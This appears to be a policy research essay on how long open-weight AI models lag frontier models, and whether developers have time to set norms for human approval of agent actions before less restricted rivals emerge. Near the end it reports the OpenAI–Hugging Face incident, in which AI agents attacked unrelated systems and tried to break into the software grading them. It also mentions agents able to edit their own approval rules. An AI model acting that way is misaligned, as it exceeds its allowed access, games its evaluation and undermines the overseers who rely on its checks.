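A leader that halves its speed stays ahead indefinitely, because the follower's own research moves at only about a fifth of the leader's former speed. The follower would overtake only if the leader slowed below that pace. But if the leader later halted completely, the follower would catch up in a little over half the time it would have needed without the slowdown.

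The model leaves out how followers would respond if the leaders paused. They might buy more chips, or they might pause too. The AI Futures Project considers it possible that followers would pause. It also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones even if they didn't pause, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer algorithms to steal.

### A forecast of zero lag

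In June 2026 Dborin, writing for the AI company Doubleword, tried a simple extrapolation of the lag between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin didn't trust the result and repeated the analysis for all 18 measures available from Artificial Analysis. The average lag was almost flat at just under five months. It had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index but had grown moderately on most other measures. Much of the headline trend came from coding, where open models had nearly caught up.

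Raschka's lag of 93 days, measured on 3 December, does not strictly test Dborin's forecast, because it comes from the Progress Index and Dborin extrapolated the Intelligence Index. It is still hard to reconcile with a lag of zero. Converted roughly to Epoch AI's index, it is about five months, which matches the flat line well.

Under the diffusion model, projecting the lag with a straight line is likely to mislead. A follower that gets much of its progress from the leaders has less to learn from them as it gets closer, so its lag should level off above zero as long as they keep advancing. To catch up completely, the follower's own research would have to be as fast as theirs. Mozilla's fitted trends, in which open models overtake closed ones within a year, are doubtful for the same reason.

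Forecasts of a stable lag have been more accurate. In February, Lambert judged that the gap was holding at about six months and thought a future lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely. Since then, the measured lag has been six months or slightly less, depending on the index.

### What could widen the lag

The strongest recent evidence for a wider lag comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) noted the contrast with Amodei's calls to slow down.

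In Gan's model, when the leader doubles its speed, its lead in capability more than doubles, from 6 units to 13.5, but the follower's lag grows only from 6.0 months to 6.8. The lag grows so little because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy each month, and because a faster leader reached any given level more recently. The lag also responds slowly, because for the first few months the follower is still reaching levels that the leader passed at its old speed.

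This result assumes that followers can close a fixed share of any gap, however large. A follower short of chips may not manage that, and the lag would then grow more. But followers can also use AI to speed up their research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and study model architectures. If the follower's own research doubles in speed along with the leader's, the projected lag stays at six months.

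Outsiders can't easily distil a model they can't use, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. If the leaders keep their best models to themselves for longer, their internal lead should grow, which gives them more time to set the sign-off norm. But the models customers can buy would then improve more slowly, and followers would catch up with them, which could leave less time to set the approval norm.

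Computing power could also widen or narrow the lag. Anthropic thinks the lag could widen if governments close the loopholes in export controls, mainly because the United States leads in computing power. The AI Futures Project expected the gap between the United States and China to stay about the same size. It added that China could catch up by concentrating its chips better than the United States does, because what counts is how much computing power one project can use.

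A follower with more chips might not look any closer to the leader at first. Gan keeps the lag at six months and varies how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research. The follower catches up in 7.6 months when diffusion supplies 41% of its initial progress, compared with 12 months when diffusion supplies 81%. Anyone planning a pause therefore needs to track followers' data centres as well as their models' scores.

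### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

The lag of open-weight models also depends on whether companies keep giving away models that are expensive to build. If they all stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month.

Lambert gives several reasons why developers release weights. Researchers experiment on the best open model, and its developer uses their findings to improve later models. Alibaba's Qwen models have replaced Meta's Llama models in this role. Governments that want AI under national control can start from an open model without depending on a foreign company's servers. Free weights also help a lesser-known developer reach businesses abroad, many of which install a model once and never replace it.

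Other developers have commercial reasons to stop releasing open models. Lambert calls competition among these models brutal because only the most successful ones find any users. He expects many small and mid-sized developers to move into niches or change their business plans. Developers near the frontier may keep their weights private because the closer a model comes to the best closed ones, the more they could charge for access.

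Developers of open models can switch to closed ones, as Meta did with Muse Spark after dominating open models until about 2025. Frontier-level open releases continued because Chinese developers had already taken Meta's place, and Amazon joined them in December. The supply would end only if nearly all of these companies stopped at about the same time. That could happen if Beijing decided that the best models were too valuable to export, or if training became too expensive for everyone but the leaders. Neither looks likely in the next year.

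A follower that closed its weights could still sell an agent without approval steps, but regulators could pressure it to stop, so users could lose access to that agent more easily than to a model they had downloaded.

### Tasks on which all models become good enough

The difference between models can stop mattering even if the lag stays the same or grows. Fogelson and colleagues show when to expect this by comparing a frontier developer, whose spending on computing power grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget who benefits only from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the difference between their models eventually shrinks to zero, because both approach the limit, though the frontier developer gets there first.

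The difference usually persists or grows on measures with no upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete or the number of nines in its reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on). The difference disappears only if performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is extremely slow.

The same two models can converge on one measure and stay apart on another. This happens in the earlier example, in which the follower makes twice as many errors as the leader, if both keep improving:

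| Leader's error rate per step | Follower's error rate per step | Difference in success on one step | Longest job with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 6.6 steps against 3.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 69 steps against 34 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 693 steps against 346 |

Customers who want an agent to answer routine emails will soon see no difference between the two models in the last row, but customers who want an agent to run a project for a month will notice that one model can do jobs twice as long as the other can.

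Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks the agent's code every few hours and cares only whether each piece is right, so the cheaper model eventually serves nearly as well. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible and always gains from a stronger model. The result is mathematical and describes the very long run, so it doesn't show whether convergence on a given task takes one year or ten. Customers may also raise their demands as models improve.

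Convergence affects the approval norm mostly through errands, such as paying a bill or booking a train. Once an open model does these almost perfectly, customers gain little from the leaders' newer models, so increasing the lag no longer protects the norm. Performance on long unsupervised projects has no such ceiling, so the leaders can keep an advantage that customers notice.

### A forecast for 2027

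The best single forecast is that the open-weight lag at the end of 2027 will be about the same as now, five months for general capability and seven months for long unsupervised work. The lag averaged over many measures has been flat, the diffusion model gives a reason for it to stay flat, and faster progress by the leaders lengthens it less than expected. Uncertainty should grow with the forecast horizon, so a reasonable range for general capability is two to ten months, compared with three to eight today.

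The lower end would require followers to keep releasing models as close to the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro was on its first day, and to do so more often. A lag beyond the upper end would probably require followers to learn much less from the leaders. In the simple version of Gan's model, halving δ would eventually double a six-month lag.

If no open model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro comes out by early July 2027, Kimi K3.1 Pro will be ten months behind on the Progress Index, and the forecast of a stable lag will need revising.

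## Judging when a less restricted rival becomes a real alternative

The window for the approval norm includes the time needed to turn a comparable model into a service people are willing to use. The window for the sign-off norm doesn't include this time, because a laboratory that lets AI run its research can start with the model alone.

### Finding somewhere to run the model

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026, which makes it a hard case for hosting. Its 2.8 trillion four-bit weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any single chip holds. In *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, Dugan (2026) calculates what customers of the hosting company DigitalOcean would pay. The cheapest suitable machine has eight AMD chips at about $4.76 an hour each, for a total of $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, whether or not anyone uses it.

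Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a production service. Renting them would cost about $220,000 a month at the same rate. The Chinese blogger 快刀青衣 (2026) estimated in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that buying them would cost over 17 million yuan, roughly $2.4 million, and that they would draw nearly 45 kilowatts of power. Northflank, another cloud company, points out that Moonshot has not published a minimum configuration.

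Few defectors need to pay any of this, because hosting firms run the model and charge by the token. DigitalOcean charges the same as Moonshot did at launch, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Dugan estimates that a heavy user uses about 50 million tokens a month and pays at most $750. Renting a whole machine makes sense only for about 40 or more such users, or for one person directing 40 busy agents.

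Hosting also took almost no time. Moonshot published the weights late in the evening of 27 July. 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, lists six overseas platforms that supported the model on release day, including Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean. 凤凰网's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026) adds that two makers of coding agents, Cursor and Cognition, built it into their products at once. The hosts had help from Moonshot, which worked with hosting firms before the release, according to its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, and wrote the special version of the serving software that K3 needs. A less organised developer's model might take weeks to reach the same hosts.

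Customers willing to use Moonshot's own servers could start even sooner. Moonshot sold access to K3 from the day of the announcement, 11 days before it published the weights. It did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison was already trying out on 23 October. The weights followed on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone could now deploy the model independently. By Raschka's rule, K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when customers willing to send data to a Chinese company could first pay for it, and 64 days behind when the weights became available to everyone else.

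A hosting firm is also poorly placed to enforce an approval norm, because it sells text by the token and can't easily tell whether a customer's software gets a person's approval before it acts. Moonshot's licence sets extra conditions for companies that resell K3 above a certain revenue, which could slow a large company that abandons the norm but not a small one.

### OpenClaw and the free harness

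The defector next needs a harness, and good ones are free. The best known is OpenClaw, which developer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. According to The Information, it runs on users' own computers with any model they choose and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

According to United Nations University's *the lobster in the machine*, OpenClaw runs in the background, wakes at regular intervals, and can send emails, execute commands and operate a browser while its owner sleeps. Sending email this way breaks the approval norm. A user can write a rule telling the agent to ask first, but *Agents Unleashed* describes the rules as a text file that both the user and the agent can edit, so the agent could in principle delete that rule. Anyone who pairs OpenClaw with a downloaded model can also remove the model's own defaults.

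The project grew fast. Willison (2026) dates its first line of code to 25 November 2025 and counted 600 contributors by mid-February. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend for the most popular open-source* reported 3.2 million users in May. The harness thus went from nothing to millions of users in less than six months, and it doesn't have to be rebuilt for the next model. OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw* describes a similar free agent that connects to more than 70 model providers, and lists it as a substitute for OpenAI's dots. When a better open model comes out, users of such software only have to change a setting to switch to it.

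OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse both came out after OpenClaw, so the leading companies had no time to set norms for agents that run personal errands before a less restricted one was available. OpenClaw didn't need a follower to catch up, since its two default models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and an open-weight Llama model from Meta. A norm that covers only the agents a company ships doesn't prevent this if the company also sells its model to people who run it in their own agent software.

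Anthropic and OpenAI reacted in opposite ways. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped its subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw. The Next Web attributes this to cost, since an agent that runs all day can make thousands of requests. OpenAI had hired Steinberger in February and promised to support an independent foundation for the project. On 2 May, four weeks after Anthropic's restriction began, it let ChatGPT subscribers run OpenClaw on their existing plans, for $23 a month including a basic management service. Neither decision was about human oversight, but if only one leading company adopted a rule on approvals, another could offer users an alternative in the same way.

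Governments have also disagreed, sometimes within one country. In March, Chinese authorities restricted state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from using OpenClaw, citing leaks and unauthorised deletion of data, but local governments in several Chinese technology hubs announced measures to build an industry around it. Tencent now sells a version for companies. Moonshot advertises Kimi Claw as round-the-clock agents that a customer can deploy in one click, and it promotes K3 for long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight". This advertising suggests that Moonshot sees autonomy as a selling point, though it doesn't establish which actions the products take without asking.

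### Integration, support and trust

Companies find open models harder to adopt than individuals do. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Larger companies were no better than smaller ones at getting open models into production, which Mozilla takes as a sign that tools, not budget, are the obstacle.

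The obstacles developers named support this interpretation. About 27% mentioned the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance, 23% the complexity of deployment, and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Concern about security ranged from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia. Developers who had given up on open models differed from those who stayed mainly in how often they named operational problems. These answers concern open models in general, and security departments probably worry more about an agent that can spend money or delete files than about a chatbot.

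Closed providers' products come with much of what open software lacks, including independent security audits, compliance with American health-privacy rules and agreements not to keep customers' data. Other firms are starting to supply this for open software. Nvidia, for example, has built a version of OpenClaw with stronger security and compliance features.

The table shows the estimated number of months each step adds after a comparable open model appears. Dated events support the low figures for hosting and the harness. The other figures are rough judgements.

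| Step | Individual or small team | Large company using open models for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 0 | 0–2 (the upper end if it buys its own machines) |
| Harness | 0 | 0–1 |
| Integration with existing systems | 0–1 | 1–3 |
| Support, security review and trust | 0 | 2–3 |
| Total | 0–1 | 3–9 |

A company faces most of the delay in the right-hand column only once. A company that already runs one open model with an approved host and harness can replace it with a better one in weeks. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey already used both open and closed models, so the delay should shrink as more companies go through it.

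### When a weaker agent without review is worth having

A follower's agent may be weaker than the leader's and still attract users if it saves them enough time. Suppose waiting for human review takes 40% of a job's elapsed time. Without review, the agent would finish the job 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 times as fast.

The share of time taken up by human review depends on the job. Anthropic's data suggested that an agent would take about four irreversible actions in every 500. If those 500 actions take two hours without review and each approval adds ten minutes, review accounts for 25% of the total time, and removing it makes the job 1.33 times as fast. An agent that writes an email in one minute and then waits ten minutes for approval spends 91% of the time waiting, so it would be 11 times as fast without review. Short tasks that end in an irreversible action therefore gain the most speed. The typical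 share can't be worked out from counts of how often people approve or refuse, because those counts leave out how long people take to answer.

Speed has to be weighed against failures, so the next table compares a closed model with review to an open model without it. It keeps the 40% and uses the success rates that METR's formula gives for time horizons of 12 hours for the closed model and just under seven hours for the open one. The last two columns show how large the loss from a failure can be before the open model stops being worth using, as a multiple of the reviewed job's elapsed time.

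| Human time for the task | Closed model succeeds | Open model succeeds | Break-even cost of a failure if review catches nothing | Break-even cost if review catches and repairs everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 94% | 20 | 6.7 |
| 1 hour | 88% | 83% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 4 hours | 71% | 61% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 12 hours | 50% | 39% | 3.6 | 0.7 |

If review catches no failures, the freer agent saves 0.4 of the job's time and fails more often only because its model is weaker. The break-even cost is then 0.4 divided by the difference between the two agents' success rates. If review catches every failure, only the freer agent's work fails, so the break-even cost is 0.4 divided by its failure rate.

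A failure usually wastes at least as much time as redoing the job would take, which counts as a loss of about 1. When review works well, the freer agent is clearly better on one-hour tasks, about equal on four-hour tasks and worse on 12-hour tasks. Even on short tasks, it is better only if mistakes do little harm. For an errand that takes ten minutes with review, review becomes worthwhile when a failure would use up a little over an hour of somebody's time. Ordering the wrong pair of shoes may fall below that threshold, but sending a confidential email to the wrong client would exceed it.

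When reviewers have stopped reading, the freer agent is the better choice at every length in the table unless a failure costs several times as much as the job. Anthropic's testers had nearly stopped reading. People who review a plan at the start of a job probably do much better. A norm that wears reviewers out with prompts therefore helps defectors by making review both slower and less valuable.

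To do as well on 12-hour tasks as it does on four-hour ones, the open model would need a time horizon three times as long. At the doubling times Mozilla estimated, that would take six to nine months. The 12-hour horizon comes from a February 2026 model, so today's agents can probably handle longer tasks than the table suggests. Even so, a less restricted rival should be able to compete on short tasks immediately and on long ones only later.

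All of this assumes the stricter version of the approval norm, in which customers can't turn approval off and developers that don't follow the norm get the whole advantage in speed. If the norm covers only defaults, customers can turn approval off themselves, so a less restricted rival can compete only on price.

### What customers choose

Usage has shifted heavily to open models when measured by volume. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August 2026 were open, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. In the same month, DeepSeek received more requests than any other developer, ending Google's 51-week run in first place. SemiAnalysis reports that the hosting firm Fireworks handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. It also thinks the nature of the work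 has changed, because hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful.

These figures overstate how easily the average customer switches. People use OpenRouter because they want to choose among models, and a company with a direct contract with Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't appear in its statistics. The comparison between Fireworks and OpenAI also uses one figure from August and one from March, in a market that grows quickly.

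Token volume is also a poor guide to spending. If open models handled half of all tokens at a third of the price of closed models, they would earn a quarter of the revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. Many customers evidently still pay more for a closed model when cheaper ones are available.

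There is some evidence that customers switch models for a better offer. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites a 2025 study by Demirer and colleagues of one marketplace, where the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative prices and capabilities. Björkegren's own research is about investors. Across 47 model releases, yields on long-term American government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, but bond prices don't show which agent a customer would pick.

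Price is also becoming a weaker reason to choose an open model. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models 70–90% cheaper than closed ones of equal ability. But in October 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek had raised its output prices in August by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. If this continues, followers will need another way to attract customers, and offering fewer approval steps would cost them almost nothing.

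None of the market data measures demand for autonomy separately. A company that moves its invoice processing to DeepSeek may do so to save money, and may keep all its existing approval steps. OpenClaw provides better evidence, because its users deliberately chose an agent that acts by itself. Many of them still wanted a leading company's model behind it, and The Next Web expected OpenAI's offer to make ChatGPT the usual choice. Interconnects calls personal agents of this kind a large and mostly ignored market for open models, though agents that run on private machines are hard to count.

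Quality keeps many customers with the leaders. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own agent tests, but SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. Interconnects predicts that closed models will dominate where one person keeps bringing new problems, and that open models will gain in repetitive automation. Such automation involves many short tasks, and someone who processes 10,000 invoices can't approve each one separately. Automated back-office work is therefore where a freer open agent is most likely to win business from the leaders.

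### Liability and accidents

A company that removes human review also takes on more of the risk. OpenClaw's licence provides the software as is and disclaims liability, so a firm whose agent deletes a client's records can't make the developers pay for the damage. The firm can buy support from someone else, but the client will still want to know who approved the deletion. Firms in law, medicine and finance therefore have reason to keep a person involved even if no norm requires it.

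The development of OpenClaw, the best-known free agent, suggests that companies want more control than its early users did. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reports that public interest had dropped substantially since its peak in March. When its makers wanted business customers, they added approval controls, role-based permissions and audit records in the new version, which was released on 30 August and is meant for teams. However, the controls are still optional, and the feature that isolates untrusted code is off by default.

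Companies had good reason to hesitate after earlier security failures. In January, researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw that let any website take over a visiting user's machine. The Next Web also reports that an audit found 824 malicious add-ons among the 10,700 in OpenClaw's marketplace, and that more than 30,000 installations were open to the internet without a password. Individuals seem to have cared less, since the software had 3.2 million users a few months later.

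The most serious known incident, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, involved a leading company. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the software that graded them. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He runs a competitor of OpenAI and used the case to argue for slower development, so his forecast deserves more caution than his description.

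Such incidents make unsupervised agents look riskier, but they may not increase demand for human approval. Suppose one unsupervised job in 1,000 goes wrong in a way that costs $50,000, for an average of $50 per job. An approval that takes ten minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time costs $10. If the employee catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, approval prevents an average of $6.80 of damage per job, which is less than it costs. An automated check that catches 89%, like Anthropic's classifier, prevents $44.50. If a widely reported accident led a company to double its estimate of the risk, it would expect the employee's approval to prevent $13.60 of damage per job, slightly more than the approval costs, and the automated check to prevent $89.

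Fear of accidents can therefore lead companies to reject an agent with no checks but still choose one that software checks and no person approves. Because the approval norm doesn't accept an automated check in place of a person, accidents strengthen it only where the law or a contract requires a human signature, or where people review carefully enough to catch what the software misses.

### The window for different users

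Adding these delays to the lag gives a different window for each kind of user. The estimates assume that leaders reach the capability now and have a strict approval norm that their customers can't turn off. They also assume a lag of five months for short or routine work and seven months for long, unsupervised projects.

| User and type of work | Window |
|---|---|
| Individuals, personal errands | Already closed |
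| Individuals and small teams, long projects | 7–8 months |
| Large companies new to open models, routine work | 8–14 months |
| Large companies new to open models, long projects | 10–16 months |
| Large companies that already run open models, long projects | 7–8 months |

For routine work, leading developers gain time to set norms only when one of them reaches a new capability. Current open models can already do many routine tasks, and for those the only delay left is the company's own, which is three to nine months. Firms that legally need a human signature may never treat an unsupervised agent as an alternative, however capable it is.

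Most of these windows would be shorter if a company with closed models, such as Meta, rejected the norms. Such a company would be less far behind the leaders than open models are, and it would already have its own servers, agent harness, support staff and customers. Even a cautious business could switch to its agents long before it was ready to run an open model.

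## Comparing the window with the time a norm takes to settle

An eight-month window is long enough for a norm that settles in six months but far too short for one that takes three years. Estimates of settling time differ widely, mostly because people disagree about when a norm counts as settled. Six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, about a week after the idea for it arose. The norm took about a week if signing the accord counts as settling it, but it had barely begun to settle if companies must also promise to act by a particular date, which none of the six had yet done.

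### Four stages from a text to a penalty

A norm usually goes through four stages, though not always in this order.

1. Text agreed: the companies or the legislators settle on the words.
2. Practice changed: the people who agreed do something they would not otherwise have done.
3. Outsiders expect it: customers, insurers and job applicants assume that a company follows the norm, and notice when it doesn't.
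4. Penalties for breach: breaking the norm costs something, such as a fine, a contract or an executive's job.

In this comparison, a norm has settled once practice has changed, outsiders expect the new practice, and breaching it has some consequence, even if only lost business. The *settling time* runs from the first serious public proposal to that point. A norm doesn't need a written text to settle. For example, the habit of asking before purchases settled without anyone negotiating it.

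### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about the pace of development. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't specify how. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Both had paused training after their models hacked outside systems in July, but largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Neither adopted a formal pause. On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China wouldn't join one.

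The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came 63 days after the letter. Its signatories were President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI (represented by its president) and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* asks each company for four layers of control:

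1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways";
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether someone fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
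4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

None of these layers covers customers' agents, open weights or foreign developers. An agent that emails a stranger without asking breaks the approval norm, but it is using an account that its owner connected, so it hasn't accessed a system in an unintended way. A company that publishes weights can monitor a model during training, but not after other people have downloaded it. All six signatories are American. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although they attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord. The accord therefore doesn't bind the developers of the best Chinese and American open-weight models in Raschka's comparison of 3 December, which were Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

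The 63 days are also a poor measure of how quickly the letter's request became a norm, because the accord does not limit the pace of development. The text also took less time than that to write. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before and sent round a draft before the lunch. A handful of companies can evidently agree on a page of principles within days if the principles require little of them.

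The later steps have been slower:

| Date | Step | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the accord | 63 |
| 4 October | The press reports that a government task force will oversee it | 68 |
| 3 December | The task force and the companies set the first deadlines | 128 |
| 31 December | Deadline for an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls | 156 |
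| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum internal standards, and target date for a board committee to review compliance | 187 |

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, is led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the Treasury Secretary among its members. Its first deadlines require the companies to hire auditors, but there is no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board review, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

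All six companies could meet every deadline without changing their practice much, because they already followed several of the recommendations (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The external audits and board committees are better signs of change than the internal controls, which leading laboratories had before the accord and which had failed to contain OpenAI's model in the Hugging Face incident.

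The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted only that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. One part of it will have some legal backing from January 2028, 15 months after the signing, when Illinois will begin requiring independent audits of frontier models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. It also reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", and on the evidence so far he is right.

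The accord could still help with a later norm on human control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could therefore add an approval or sign-off rule without first creating a forum for it.

Governments can change companies' practice faster than companies can by agreement. By September the US government had kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress describes the arrangement as a secret, de facto licensing system. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules, which the government has kept private. This arrangement reaches the second stage quickly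 but blocks the third, because customers can't expect a company to follow rules they have never seen. The rules also exempt Chinese open-weight models, which are among the models most likely to offer an alternative to a norm.

### Other AI agreements and the EU's AI Act

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft did the reverse. Neither text requires a person to approve an agent's actions, and neither has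 the signatures of all the companies that an approval norm would need.

An earlier promise shows how long AI companies take to do what they say they will. Anthropic published the first policy linking safety measures to its models' capabilities in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month, nine months after the promise and about 17 months after Anthropic's policy. They had a fixed deadline, and missing it would have been publicly embarrassing. A framework is also much easier to produce than a change in how a product works.

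Legislation takes longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators reached a deal on the text in December 2023, 32 months later. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its first bans applied in February 2025, and fines for breaking them became possible that August. The duties on human oversight of high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Under the Commission's proposed delay, some would start after 79 months. ChatGPT appeared 19 months into the process, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal had not anticipated. Even if a slow norm settles in time, it may be out of date.

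### Two older industry schemes

The American nuclear industry is an encouraging precedent. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island happened on 28 March 1979, and by December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operators to inspect one another's plants. Inspections began in 1980. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) attributes this speed to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

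The institute took much longer, eight years, to show that it could punish a member, and it needed a government regulator to act first. In March 1987 government regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 the institute's president harshly criticised the management of the plant's owner, whose top executives soon left.

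AI companies also share a fate to some extent, since one company's accident can bring regulation on all of them. But most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a strict utility didn't lose customers to a lax one. AI companies compete for the same customers, so the institute's first year is closer to a best case than a typical one.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, was slower. Canadian producers launched it in 1985, after the December 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical firms up to 1996 and found no sign that the programme had made members improve faster. The association introduced compulsory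 outside certification only in the 2000s. The American programme had a text about four years after Bhopal, but judged by its effect on emissions, it had still not settled after 12 years.

| Case and starting point | Text agreed | Practice changed | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, from the employees' letter | 2 months | First deadlines at 5–6 months | None |
| AI safety frameworks, from Anthropic's policy | 8 months | 17 months | None |
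| EU AI Act, from the Commission's proposal | 32 months | 45 months for the first bans | 51 months for the first fines |
| Nuclear operators' institute, from the accident | About 9 months | 1–2 years | About 9 years |
| Responsible Care in the United States, from Bhopal | About 4 years | No measurable effect on emissions by year 12 | Compulsory certification after about 20 years |

The table leaves out the third stage because outsiders' expectations can rarely be dated. It also includes only schemes that produced a written text, so it makes norms seem to settle faster and more reliably than they do. For AI companies acting voluntarily, 18 months is a reasonable middle estimate of how long a norm takes to settle. Settling in six months would require a frightening accident or unusual government pressure, and three years would not be surprising.

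### The adaptation buffer

Published estimates of how long society has to prepare for a new AI capability often measure something other than the window. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread the *adaptation buffer*. She doubts that anyone can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for long, and recommends using the buffer to strengthen defences, for example by fixing vulnerable software before many attackers can exploit it.

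The buffer and the window both begin when a leading developer first reaches the capability, but they can end at very different times. The buffer lasts until many people have the capability. The window closes as soon as users can get the capability without the norm, so one company can end it by offering a closed model without the norm while the capability is still scarce. The window can also outlast the buffer if every follower keeps the approval norm, because users would then have no alternative even once capable agents were widespread.

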